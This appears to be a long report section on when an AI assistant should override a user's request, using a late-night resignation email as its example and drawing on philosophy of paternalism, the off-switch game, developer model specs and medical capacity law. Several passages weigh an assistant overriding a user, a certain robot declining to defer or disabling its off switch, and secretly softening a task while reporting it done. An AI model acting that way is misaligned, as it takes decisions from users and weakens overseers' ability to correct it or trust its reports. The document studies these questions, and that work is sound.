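The guide dog is one of the easiest cases. The handler wants to cross the road alive, she can't see the car, and she would take back her command at once if she could see it. So p is close to 1 and C_c is enormous. In the resignation email case, the user may have forgotten the bonus, but the assistant can remind her. After that, the argument for overriding her has to rest on the claim that she is reasoning badly about facts she already has.

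### Conly's defence of coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends acting on what a person would want. She imagines a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would tell him what it was, and if he refused to believe her, she would pull his arm away. She thinks letting him drink it out of respect for his decision would be cruel.

Conly argues that ordinary life is full of similar cases. People usually know what they want but are bad at choosing how to get it. Smokers, for instance, typically wish they had never started. Warnings don't help much, because smokers already "sort of know" the risks without grasping what those risks mean for them. She therefore thinks the state should ban cigarettes. She denies that this is disrespectful, because the state would be judging people's abilities accurately and helping them reach their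 own goals.

Soft paternalists need a line between voluntary and involuntary choices. Conly doubts that anyone can draw it, because people can be more or less informed and think more or less clearly. The only test she accepts is whether interfering does more good than harm. This is close to comparing expected harms. She counts people's frustration at interference as a harm, which Milli and colleagues' model does not, but under her test enough benefit can outweigh it.

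Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who favours gentler "nudges", reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2013 and listed her four conditions for coercion. The activity must go against the person's own long-term ends. The measure must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and it must be more effective than the alternatives.

Holding the resignation email to save the user's bonus would meet the first condition if she wants both to leave and to get the money. It would probably fail the last condition, because a reminder would work just as well. Suppose she reads the reminder and tells the assistant to send the email anyway. She may care more about leaving tonight than about the bonus, or she may only "sort of know" what losing the money will mean next month, in which case Conly's reasoning could support overriding her. The assistant would have a hard time telling which.

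Sunstein's main objections concern this difficulty. People differ, and someone who keeps putting off a diet may just care more about good meals than about losing weight. An observer who overlooks some of a person's ends will see errors that aren't there, which is the problem of missing features again. A review of *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives harder examples, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility and doctors who risk their lives to prove a hypothesis. The reviewer also objects that Conly treats liberty as one value among others, to be traded for health or long life.

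Conly's argument does not obviously carry over to an assistant. She wants governments to intervene, and explicitly does not want individuals interfering with each other. A law is public, and voters can remove the people who passed it. An assistant that holds back an email applies a rule in private to one person, who may never have heard of it. Conly's argument doesn't support silent overrides, since one of her complaints about nudges is that they manipulate people.

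An assistant, however, can treat users individually in a way that a law can't. In *The nanny state* (2013), a Star Tribune article, Conly accepts that a limit on the size of sugary drinks will stop some people from doing what they really want, much as speed limits bind people who could drive safely at 90 miles per hour. Laws have to suit the majority. If an assistant could tell two users apart, it could hold one user's email and send the other's, which would answer part of Sunstein's objection.

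### A mode for long-term well-being

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that this rewards whatever pleases the user at that moment. This works for summaries and code, where the user can judge the result immediately. It works less well for relationships and hard decisions, where what people want to hear often differs from what helps them. They cite studies in which models endorsed questionable views of a situation far more often than people did, and in which users readily followed a model's personal advice but were no better off.

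One proposal is for every provider to offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being, which users could switch on. Training for this mode would reward later outcomes, including less regret. Users would also choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

To measure regret, the provider could ask willing users days or weeks later how things turned out. It could also train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation, or reward conversations that lead to less regret. This would make retractions easier to observe, but only for requests that the assistant had carried out.

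Anderson and colleagues accept that such a mode could be paternalistic. They answer that users choose it, that the model briefly explains any pushback in terms of the evidence and the user's own goals, and that users can always overrule it or switch to a less demanding mode. They concede that some paternalism remains, because defaults and labels also steer people, and they want someone to audit those choices. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which also calls for AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her longer-term good.

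By this report's definition, the well-being mode does not override the user. A coach would tell the user that she seems angry and ask whether, in the morning, she would still want to resign. If she insisted, the coach would send the email. The proposal therefore supports estimating regret more accurately and being more candid about those estimates, but not acting on them against her wishes.

Because of that restraint, a user who picks the coach on a calm Sunday can switch to the concierge at 11 pm on a bad Tuesday, and the concierge then sends the email without comment. On Conly's view this is a serious flaw, because the safeguard disappears when the user most needs it. But the ability to switch is a large part of Anderson and colleagues' answer to the charge of paternalism.

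## The case for doing what was asked

An assistant asked to send a user's resignation email might comply because the decision belongs to her, or because she is more likely than the assistant to know whether she should resign. People often make both arguments at once, but one can apply without the other. If the assistant understood her perfectly, it would have no reason to defer to her knowledge, but the decision would still be hers. If she were delirious, she might lose the right to have her request carried out, but the assistant could still be badly wrong about what she would want.

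### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill gave the standard example of justified interference in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the onlooker may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether his reasons for crossing are good enough, so the onlooker should warn him and then let him cross. Mill makes an exception for children, the delirious and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

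The resignation email looks more like the risky bridge. Unlike falling into a river, leaving a job is something many people want, and the assistant has time to mention the bonus. On this reading, it should warn her and then send the email. But she wrote it while angry at 11 pm. One could argue for holding it because she is in the state of excitement Mill had in mind, though he does not say how excited a person must be to justify stepping in.

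### Feinberg's personal sovereignty

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a much more detailed position in *Harm to Self* (1986). Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains it at length before attacking it. Feinberg holds that each person has a right of *personal sovereignty*, modelled on the sovereignty of nations. Someone who rashly risks his life is risking something that "belongs to him and to no one else", so the decision is his, even if he decides badly.

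This right rules out hard paternalism, which would protect competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices, but it allows soft paternalism. If a man reaches for a shaker of white poison because he thinks it is salt, he has not chosen to eat poison, and Feinberg would let others stop him.

For Feinberg, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person is forced into it, bases it on a mistake about a relevant fact, is too emotional to think clearly, reasons badly, or gives it too little thought. He requires only that the choice be "voluntary enough", a standard that depends on how large and how irreversible the possible harm is. Doctors have applied the same idea to patients' competence.

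The email does badly on this list. The user is angry, has forgotten about the bonus, may have thought about resigning for only ten minutes, and can't take the resignation back without her employer's consent. A soft paternalist could hold the email and still claim to respect her sovereignty. So Feinberg's view supports a firm default of complying with requests that people make calmly and with the relevant facts, probably most requests, but it gives a much weaker reason to comply with this one.

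Feinberg is firmer about regret. Suppose young people know that older smokers tend to wish they had never started, but smoke anyway because it suits their self-image. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, their later regret does not make the choice involuntary, and a ban would take the decision away from the people entitled to make it. The same goes for someone who takes out a loan she will later regret.

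For a follower of Feinberg, the retraction probability therefore measures the wrong thing. Suppose the user writes, "I know I'll regret this tomorrow, but send it." The assistant might reasonably put p, the probability that she would retract the request after more thought, at 0.9, and under the threshold formula it would hold the email. But if she has the facts and is thinking clearly at 11 pm, her choice is voluntary and the assistant should send it. Because ignorance and anger lead to regret, a high p usually accompanies a less voluntary choice, but a voluntary choice can also have a high p.

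Feinberg was writing mainly about criminal law, and an assistant that holds back an email imposes no criminal penalty. He accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Arneson can't tell whether Feinberg would condemn a private person who exaggerates the dangers of smoking to a friend for her own good. But Arneson reads Feinberg's personal sovereignty as a right against individuals as well as the state, and on that reading, it would apply to whoever designs or runs an assistant.

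### Arneson's objections

Arneson argues that no such right can be absolute. A right protects some interest, and a breach can damage that interest badly or hardly at all. A seat-belt law and a religious government that dictates every important choice in people's lives are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law does far less damage to self-determination. When the interference is slight and the person stands to lose something enormous, he considers it fanaticism to insist on the right. The damage done by holding an email for nine hours is closer to that of a seat-belt law.

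He also thinks soft paternalism is an awkward compromise. Nations are entitled to govern themselves badly, so the United States would have no right to send troops into Mexico to correct economic policies based on false theories. If people are sovereign in the same way, they should be free to make ignorant and impulsive choices too. Some people are impulsive by nature and like being that way, so a woman who resigns in a rage may be acting in character. A *hard antipaternalist* would therefore protect any uncoerced choice by a competent adult that does not wrong anyone else.

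Soft paternalism also leaves people free to ruin their lives, provided they do so voluntarily, so soft paternalists who object to this view on that ground face the same objection. Arneson argues that the difference between a choice that is voluntary enough and one that falls just short can't matter that much morally. Because of luck, people can live very well without choosing carefully, or make a series of careful choices that all end in disaster.

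Arneson's last objection is that a rule against paternalism harms people who choose badly more than people who choose well. Those who choose badly often do so through no fault of their own, and they tend to have worse lives. He therefore calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". A default of compliance does little harm to a user who has never sent an email she regretted, but more to one who sends a furious resignation every few months.

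This objection is serious, but it assumes that the paternalism is intelligent. A bad chooser benefits only if whoever overrules her chooses better. If the assistant also chooses badly, she has to live with its mistakes as well as her own. Arneson also argues only that hard paternalism can sometimes be acceptable, not that it is generally a good policy, so someone who accepts his whole argument could still want assistants to comply nearly all the time.

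### Protecting defective choices

*The Duty Against Paternalism* (2003), a Princeton dissertation, argues for protecting even choices that rest on confusion or bad reasoning. It says soft paternalists should take freedom as their ideal instead of autonomy. Only rational creatures can have autonomy, so soft paternalists see little to protect in a defective choice. But an animal or a small child can be free without being rational, so a person's freedom is worth protecting even when she chooses poorly. Protecting it means not interfering without her consent.

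That sounds like a very strong case for sending the email. Her anger and her forgotten bonus would no longer count against her. But the dissertation adds that consent can come after the interference, so a concerned person may sometimes step in before getting it. An assistant could hold the email at 11 pm, hoping she will agree at 8 am that this was right. Feinberg would not accept this, because he thinks later approval does not make the interference any less paternalistic.

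Later consent also has to be consent to the override itself. The user might be relieved that the email never went out and still object to an assistant that ignores her instructions. If the assistant overrides her without telling her, she can't consent because she doesn't know it happened.

### Adding autonomy harm to the threshold

Suppose that every override harms the user's autonomy by a fixed amount, a, whether or not she would have retracted the request. The expected cost of overriding becomes (1 − p) × C_o + a, and the threshold becomes

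p* = (C_o + a) / (C_o + C_c)

In the email case, C_o is 10 and C_c is 40. An autonomy harm of 10 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4. At p = 0.3, the expected harm is 17 from overriding and 12 from complying, so the assistant should send the email it would otherwise have held. An autonomy harm of 40 raises the threshold to 1. Even if the assistant were certain that she would retract the request, overriding would do her as much harm as it prevented.

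If later consent counts, an override wrongs the user only when she would have stood by her request. On this view, a is added to C_o, and the threshold becomes (C_o + a) / (C_o + a + C_c).

| Autonomy harm, a | Threshold if every override does this harm | Threshold if only wrongful overrides do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.56 |

The second version simplifies by treating retraction as consent, but it shows why it matters whether a correct override wrongs anyone. If a correct override wrongs no one, no finite harm to autonomy can rule out overriding altogether.

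For a soft paternalist, overriding her request harms her autonomy only if her choice was voluntary, so the assistant should multiply the autonomy harm, a, by the probability that it was. If a is 40 and there is an even chance that the choice was voluntary, the expected harm is 20 and the threshold is 0.6. If the assistant is sure that she is acting on a mistake, the expected harm is zero and the threshold goes back to 0.2. A hard antipaternalist would keep the full 40 in both cases.

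### Whether a right can be a cost

Nobody has measured a, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Some philosophers would object to the formula even if a were known, because it treats a right as one more thing to weigh.

If a is finite, it describes a right that enough harm can outweigh. An autonomy harm of 40 ruled out holding the resignation email, but if the stakes were ten times higher and C_c were 400, the same harm would give a threshold of 50/410, or about 0.12. Arneson thinks rights work this way. He calls them "spongy all the way through", and contrasts his view with those of Ronald Dworkin, who described rights as trumps, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought they were spongy with a core of iron. He would probably also want a to vary with the form of the override. At the original stakes, if a nine-hour delay did 2 points of autonomy harm and a secretly rewritten letter did 30, their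 thresholds would be 0.24 and 0.8, with other costs unchanged.

A right that works as a trump needs different mathematics, such as a *lexicographic* ordering. This ranks options as a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter, with later letters used only to break ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses one to give a shutdown instruction priority over everything else a system is doing. An assistant could likewise check first whether each option sets aside a voluntary choice, and consider other costs only when the options tie on that.

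This works if the assistant knows which choices are voluntary. If it is unsure, even a tiny chance of violating the right outweighs any amount of harm. The assistant would then have to let the man eat the poison if there were one chance in a million that he knew what it was. A defender can avoid this by saying that the right lapses once the choice is, say, 99% likely to be involuntary. But then she has to explain why the figure is 99% and not 90%, which is hard to do without comparing the harm of a violation with the harm of standing by. So violating a right doesn't have to count as one more harm to be weighed, but an assistant that is unsure whether the right applies will probably end up with a threshold anyway.

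### The off-switch game

Mill also argued that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Arneson reports that Feinberg considered Mill's opposition to paternalism merely contingent because it rests on arguments of this kind. It depends on the results of interference and could change if someone else knew better.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes mathematically when a machine does better by deferring to a person. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for the person, and she knows more than the robot does about which. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, so staying on has no value in itself.

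In the email case, the action is holding the email, and switching off corresponds to sending it instead. To defer, the assistant tells her it would rather hold the email and then does whatever she decides.

Suppose an override is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting on it without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the assistant defers and she always decides correctly, she accepts the good overrides and rejects the bad ones, so deferring is worth 6. If she decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

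0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The assistant should defer to the user whenever she is wrong less often than it would be. If overriding her would be a mistake 40% of the time, deferring is better as long as her error rate is below 40%. If the assistant is 90% sure that the override is good, deferring is better only while her error rate is below 10%.

With the point values from the email case and p = 0.3, holding the email gains 40 points with probability 0.3 and loses 10 with probability 0.7, for an expected value of 5 points. Deferring has an expected value of 12 − 19e points, so it is better when e is below about 0.37.

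A single error rate is probably too simple, because the users who would later retract the request are the ones most likely to insist on it at 11 pm. Suppose users who mean to resign always say so, but 80% of those who would regret it also tell the assistant to send the email. Deferring then prevents regret in only 6% of cases and is worth 2.4 points, less than the 5 points from overriding. If only half of those who would regret it insist, deferring is worth 6 points, more than overriding. The better choice therefore depends on how often hearing the assistant's proposal makes an angry person reconsider.

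The game also supports a particular kind of compliance, in which the assistant states its objection and then lets the user decide. A user who has heard the objection and says "send it" has made the decision that the game describes. If the assistant sends the email without objecting, she can't use what she knows to judge the assistant's alternative.

### Uncertainty and error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. It gains because her decision is evidence about the action. If she switches the robot off, the action was likely bad. Being shut down by a lightning strike would provide no such evidence, so the robot would have no reason to want it.

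For a person who makes mistakes, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The benefit of deferring, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that she corrects the robot)

Responsiveness is how much more likely she is, on average, to allow an action when it is worth one more point to her. The first term is larger when the robot is unsure and her decisions reflect what is good for her. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her corrections were random.

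Suppose the robot's belief about an action's value has a mean of 2 points. The table shows the benefit of deferring to someone who never errs, and to someone whose estimate of the value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | She never errs | She misjudges slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3.07 | 3.05 |
| 1 point | 0.01 | −0.05 |

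A person's small errors hardly matter when the robot is very unsure, but when it is fairly sure, her opinion adds so little that the same errors make deferring to her a mistake.

In their example of a justified refusal to defer, a self-driving car is taking a toddler, its only passenger, to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The user with the resignation email is very different because, even in a bad mood, she knows far more about her job than the assistant does.

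In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't fix that by making it as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot gets little done.

The model covers only a single decision, and it assumes that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. An assistant that can read a user's old emails has other sources. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the model's assumptions about the robot's belief and the person's errors typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of errors, and finds that the robot's best choice depends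 on just five statistics.

The argument also gets weaker as the assistant learns. Milli and colleagues' robot obeyed less as it saw more of a person's orders, and in the off-switch game a robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what the person wants.

### A system with no doubts

Benavoli and colleagues study a version of the game in which a person first gives the robot examples of her preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate the value of a new action. It can then act, do nothing or defer to her. They prove that if the robot has no uncertainty and she sometimes errs, deferring is never its best choice.

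Suppose the assistant is certain that holding the email is worth 5 points. If it holds the email, it expects 5 points. If it asks her first and there is a 90% chance that she agrees, it expects 4.5, so by its own estimate asking can only make things worse. If it is certain that holding the email would do harm, it should send it without asking, because asking gives her a chance to accept a bad idea.

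If a person never errs, a robot with no uncertainty does equally well whether or not it defers to her. But if asking her takes even a little time or attention, the robot should never defer.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with no uncertainty about what a person wants won't defer to her, even when it is wrong. They tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy examples of a person's preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, and even a rough approximation of that uncertainty gave results close to those of the most accurate method.

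These results are about ideal systems that maximize expected value, and a language model that has learned to follow instructions may defer for other reasons. But they support a firm default of compliance rather than a case-by-case estimate that usually favours compliance. Kaddour and colleagues found that AI agents were often badly overconfident, and an overconfident assistant that works out for itself when to defer will do so too rarely. It will be most willing to override when it has failed to notice its own ignorance. A rule that does not depend on the assistant's confidence avoids this, but the assistant will also comply in some cases where its confidence was justified.

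### What developers tell their models to do

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. Its first general principle is to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and its second is to minimize harm. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the main August 2026 changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the model can do, not adults' freedom to decide for themselves.

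OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company wants its models to follow a *chain of command* rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI's rules rank above developers' instructions, which rank above users'. If models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company says, OpenAI would be ruling on moral questions for a huge number of people. This is close to the argument from rights. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification.

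OpenAI makes a similar argument about knowledge. It says the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", what she intends or what safeguards exist elsewhere, so models need specific rules and can't work everything out from general goals.

The rules that users can't change mostly cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the chain of command, with extra protections for users under 18. An adult's resignation email doesn't fall under any of these. Under the closest guidance, which is about side effects, a model acting on someone's behalf should try to minimize irreversible actions and avoid bad surprises while still getting the task done. That might justify checking with her before sending the email, but calling the email itself a side effect would be a stretch, since sending it is the task.

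OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can change, so an assistant that quietly moved the email to drafts and reported it as sent would be breaking OpenAI's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet follow all of these rules, and describes the document that contains them as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can voice concerns about a request and then carry it out. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. In the threshold formula, this corresponds to a large but finite value of *a*. Anthropic is stricter about secretly weakened answers. Claude may decline all or part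 of a task, but it must not deliver a weaker result while pretending to have done its best, which Anthropic regards as dishonest. By that standard, Claude could openly refuse to send the resignation email, but it could not soften the email and let the user believe that her own version had gone out.

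## Raising the bar with the stakes: the debate in medicine

Feinberg's "voluntary enough" standard gets stricter as the possible harm grows. Medicine has a similar rule, which doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued about since 1984. It concerns *decision-making capacity*, or competence, which is the ability to understand the options and their consequences, judge them by one's own values and choose. If a patient has enough of this ability, her decision stands; if not, someone else decides for her. People have the ability to different degrees, so doctors have to settle how much is enough.

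### The sliding scale

In *Deciding for Others* (1986), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended the best-known middle position, the *sliding scale*. The riskier a patient's choice, the more decision-making ability she needs before doctors must respect it. She needs very little to choose between two similar antibiotics, but a lot to stop life-sustaining treatment. English judges reasoned the same way in a 1992 case about refusing treatment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

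One argument for the scale compares two errors. A doctor can overrule a competent patient, which disrespects her autonomy, or act on an incompetent patient's decision, which exposes her to harm. As the risk grows, failing to protect an incompetent patient becomes the worse mistake, so the bar for competence should rise. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) found this argument in Buchanan and Brock's work and in earlier articles by James Drane.

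These errors resemble wrongful override and wrongful compliance, but they depend on the patient's competence, not on whether she would retract her decision. A doctor who respects a competent patient's refusal of an operation makes no error in this sense, even if the patient later bitterly regrets it. If the patient is incompetent, a doctor who goes along with her fails to protect her, even if she never changes her mind.

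### The arguments for and against

Berens and Kim reviewed 36 articles and five books in English that argue for or against the scale. Of these 41 publications, 22 support raising the required ability with the risk, 12 support raising only the required evidence, and seven support neither. The count is weak evidence about who is right. Drane, Buchanan and Brock wrote five of the 22 between them, Kim himself wrote another, and Mark Wicclair, a leading critic, wrote three of the 12.

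The most common argument for the scale, made in 17 publications, is that it fits how people already judge competence. Fourteen argue that it balances self-determination against well-being, though few explain how. A more interesting argument is that a single bar would be more paternalistic. A bar high enough for refusing life-saving surgery would also prevent many people from choosing their own antibiotic. Critics who want a single bar also have to say where to set it.

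Most objections concern paternalism. A doctor who dislikes a patient's choice can call it risky, raise the standard for competence and find her incompetent. Eight publications also argue that the sliding scale makes doctors' duty to respect competent patients' decisions meaningless, because "competent" comes to mean "someone whose decision we are prepared to respect". Brock replied that this would follow only if disagreement with the patient were enough for a finding of incompetence. On the sliding scale her abilities still count, and a patient with enough ability is allowed to make a disastrous choice.

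Other critics think the intuition behind the scale is about complexity rather than risk, since risky decisions are often hard to understand. But some risky decisions are simple, as even some opponents of the scale accept. For example, anyone can understand resigning from a job, even though it is hard to undo.

Part of the disagreement is about what "competence" means. Of the 17 publications that count factors outside the patient's mind towards competence, 16 support the scale. None of the nine that treat competence purely as mental ability do. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, take the second view and separate whether a patient is competent from whether to respect her decision. A doctor who overrules a competent patient then has to defend it as paternalism and can't justify it by calling her incompetent.

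Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, agrees that the scale tends to conceal paternalism, but he wants doctors to practice it openly. They should weigh the harm, how important the decision is by the patient's own values, how much overriding her would infringe her autonomy, and how well she can make decisions. He accepts that this abandons the firm line between soft and hard paternalism. His list resembles the threshold formula with autonomy harm included, although he assigns no numbers.

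### Stricter criteria or clearer evidence

In the 12 publications in the middle group, higher stakes require more certainty that the patient meets the standard, but the standard itself stays the same.

Suppose doctors could score decisional ability from 0 to 100, and 50 is enough for ordinary decisions. A patient wants to refuse a life-saving operation. If higher stakes require stricter criteria, she needs 80. If they require clearer evidence, she still needs 50, but the doctor must be 95% sure that her ability is at least that high. Suppose also that a test is the doctor's only evidence, and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

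| What the doctor knows | Stricter criteria: she needs 80 | Clearer evidence: 95% sure of at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One test gives 65 | She fails | She fails for now (93% sure) |
| Two tests average 65 | She fails | She passes (98% sure) |
| Her ability is exactly 65 | She fails | She passes |

If higher stakes call for clearer evidence that a patient is competent to decide, a patient of middling ability can provide it by taking another test, but no amount of testing will help her if they call for stricter criteria that she doesn't meet. Some writers doubt that the two views differ in practice, and they may well be right when doctors have time for only one rough test.

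A requirement for clearer evidence is also easier to derive from how bad the two errors are. By the threshold formula, a doctor should insist on being 95% sure that a patient is competent if failing to protect an incompetent patient is 19 times as bad as overruling a competent one. That calculation doesn't change how much ability counts as enough. Alec Buchanan (2004), in *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment*, offers a related explanation: the law requires more capacity when more is at stake because serious consequences call for more room for error. On that reading, a bar of 80 could be a bar of 50 plus a safety margin, which should shrink as tests improve.

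None of the critics in Berens and Kim's review objected to the demand for clearer evidence. It is therefore the less controversial way to take the stakes into account, at least where someone can gather the evidence.

### Competent to accept but not to refuse

Under the sliding scale, a patient might be competent to accept an operation, which is the safe choice, but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accepted this implication. Eleven publications object to it, and some call it incoherent. The objection is that a patient who understands the operation well enough to accept it also understands it well enough to refuse it.

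Brock answered that accepting and refusing treatment are separate decisions, which a patient reaches by different reasoning. Others say the difference lies in when a doctor should start to doubt the patient's competence. Doctors presume that patients are competent and investigate only when something seems wrong, and a dangerous refusal is a better reason to investigate than agreement with the doctor's advice.

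Den Hartogh accepts that last point and draws a limit from it. Competence matters because it gives a patient the authority to decide, and that authority can't depend on which option she picks. A government with the authority to decide which side of the road people drive on can choose either side. So if doctors investigate a refusal and find the patient incompetent, her consent would have been invalid too. If she then changes her mind and agrees, they still need permission from her legal representative. But this argument only rules out setting different standards for accepting and refusing the same treatment. Deciding whether to operate can still require more ability than choosing between antibiotics.

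The same reasoning applies to the resignation email. If the user is too angry at 11 pm to decide to resign, she is also too angry to decide to stay, so an assistant can't dismiss "send it" as anger and then treat "actually, don't" ten minutes later as her considered view. It can still act on the second message, because she can still decide either way in the morning if the email hasn't been sent.

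### What psychiatrists say they do

For *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues interviewed 26 psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand who assess patients in general hospitals. The psychiatrists described 73 cases they had found hard to judge.

Several people in this debate raise the bar for decision-making capacity as the risk rises, which one of them calls a "sliding scale". Others keep the bar fixed and look for more evidence. Some are uneasy about linking capacity to risk at all, because a patient with cognitive impairment who wants to do something risky can end up having to prove her capacity, when the psychiatrist should have to prove she lacks it. But they broadly agree that higher stakes call for a more intensive assessment and more effort to support the patient.

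In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then established that some foods were less likely to make her choke than the team had thought, and the psychiatrist judged that she had capacity. The hospital had also made mealtimes more flexible, but the psychiatrist thought the lower risk had influenced the new judgment.

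The assessors had trouble with patients who were angry or distressed. One asked whether extreme anger could count as an impairment of mind, and others warned against treating every upset patient as mentally ill. Some worried about irreversible decisions that patients might want to take back once their emotions had cooled. They would postpone the assessment if they could, or ask whether the decision was inconsistent with the person's values.

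The closest case to the resignation email is a man with an old leg injury who demanded an amputation, although his surgeon preferred a more conservative treatment. The psychiatrist thought the man cared more about winning the argument than about a good outcome, but found that he had capacity because he had always been like this. He had the operation and did very well, partly because he was determined to prove himself right. The case shows how a decision that looks like temper can express someone's settled character, though one good result doesn't vindicate the psychiatrist's method.

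The psychiatrists were describing cases they chose themselves, so their accounts are better evidence of how assessors reason than of how often assessors are right. Several admitted that their own values affect their judgments. One reported having a much lower threshold than many colleagues for finding patients capable, probably from valuing autonomy more.

### Unwise decisions under the Mental Capacity Act

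The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take a decision away from someone. Under section 1, others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. They may not treat him as unable to decide until they have taken "all practicable steps to help him" without success, and they may not do so "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

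There is some disagreement over the word "merely", which could allow an assessor to count the consequences of a decision as one consideration among several. A reviewer of *A Clinician's Brief Guide to the Mental Capacity Act* accepts this, but objects to the guide's claim that the threshold depends partly on the resulting harm. The reviewer thinks a threshold that varies with the consequences is arguably contrary to the Act.

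In 2015 a judge applied the strict reading to a woman known as C, who had damaged her kidneys with an overdose and was refusing the dialysis that would keep her alive. A doctor testified that her black-and-white thinking prevented her from weighing the risks and benefits. Her daughters testified that the refusal fitted her life and values. C had once agreed to treatment after an hour's talk with her father and a friend, but was refusing again by the time of the hearing. The judge found that she had capacity and held that the outcome of her decision was irrelevant to that question.

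Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2021), in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*, argue that a choice's harmfulness should sometimes be decisive in judging competence. They see a tension in the judge's principles, because he wanted assessors to consider the specific decision but ignore where it would lead. The journal published 13 replies. The title of one summarizes the evidence view, that riskier decisions need clearer evidence of capacity but not stricter criteria.

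The user with the resignation email has capacity under the Act's principles, even if resigning is foolish. Helping her decide would include reminding her about the bonus. Her anger would matter only if someone could show that it had left her unable to decide, which is much harder to show than a 30% chance of regret.

### Guessing for someone who can't answer

When a patient lacks capacity, a *surrogate*, often a relative, decides for her and usually tries to choose what she would have wanted. Studies suggest surrogates are not very good at guessing this. In *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research*, Johansson and Broström (2016) ask what a surrogate should do when researchers want to enroll the patient in a study that will not benefit her.

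Suppose the surrogate thinks there is a 50% chance that she would have agreed. Flipping a coin might seem fair, since either mistake goes against her wishes. Johansson and Broström argue that wrongly enrolling her is worse than wrongly leaving her out, because of three asymmetries:

- **Burden.** Even a harmless study takes time, may involve a blood test and may put private data at risk. Leaving her out of a study that offers her nothing costs her nothing.
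- **Instrumentalization.** This means using a person merely for the benefit of others. Consent normally protects people from it, but she can't consent. Enrolling her on a guess risks using her in this way, and leaving her out doesn't.
- **Rights.** The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* forbids medical experiments on people without their free consent. No recognized right entitles anyone to join a study that won't benefit them.

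So a surrogate who is seriously unsure should refuse. Johansson and Broström don't say how sure the surrogate must be, because that depends on how much weight the patient's wishes carry against these risks. If wrongly enrolling her were four times as bad as wrongly leaving her out, the threshold formula would require the surrogate to be more than 80% sure that she would have agreed. Johansson and Broström accept that medical research would suffer if every surrogate reasoned this way, but they argue only that a surrogate's job is to protect one person, and they take no view on how society should deal with the harm to research.

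Every step of this argument assumes that the study has nothing to offer her, so it doesn't support a general rule of refusing when in doubt. A surrogate who turns down useful treatment also puts her at risk. If an experimental drug might save her life, leaving her out could be the more serious mistake, and she may have a right to be included.

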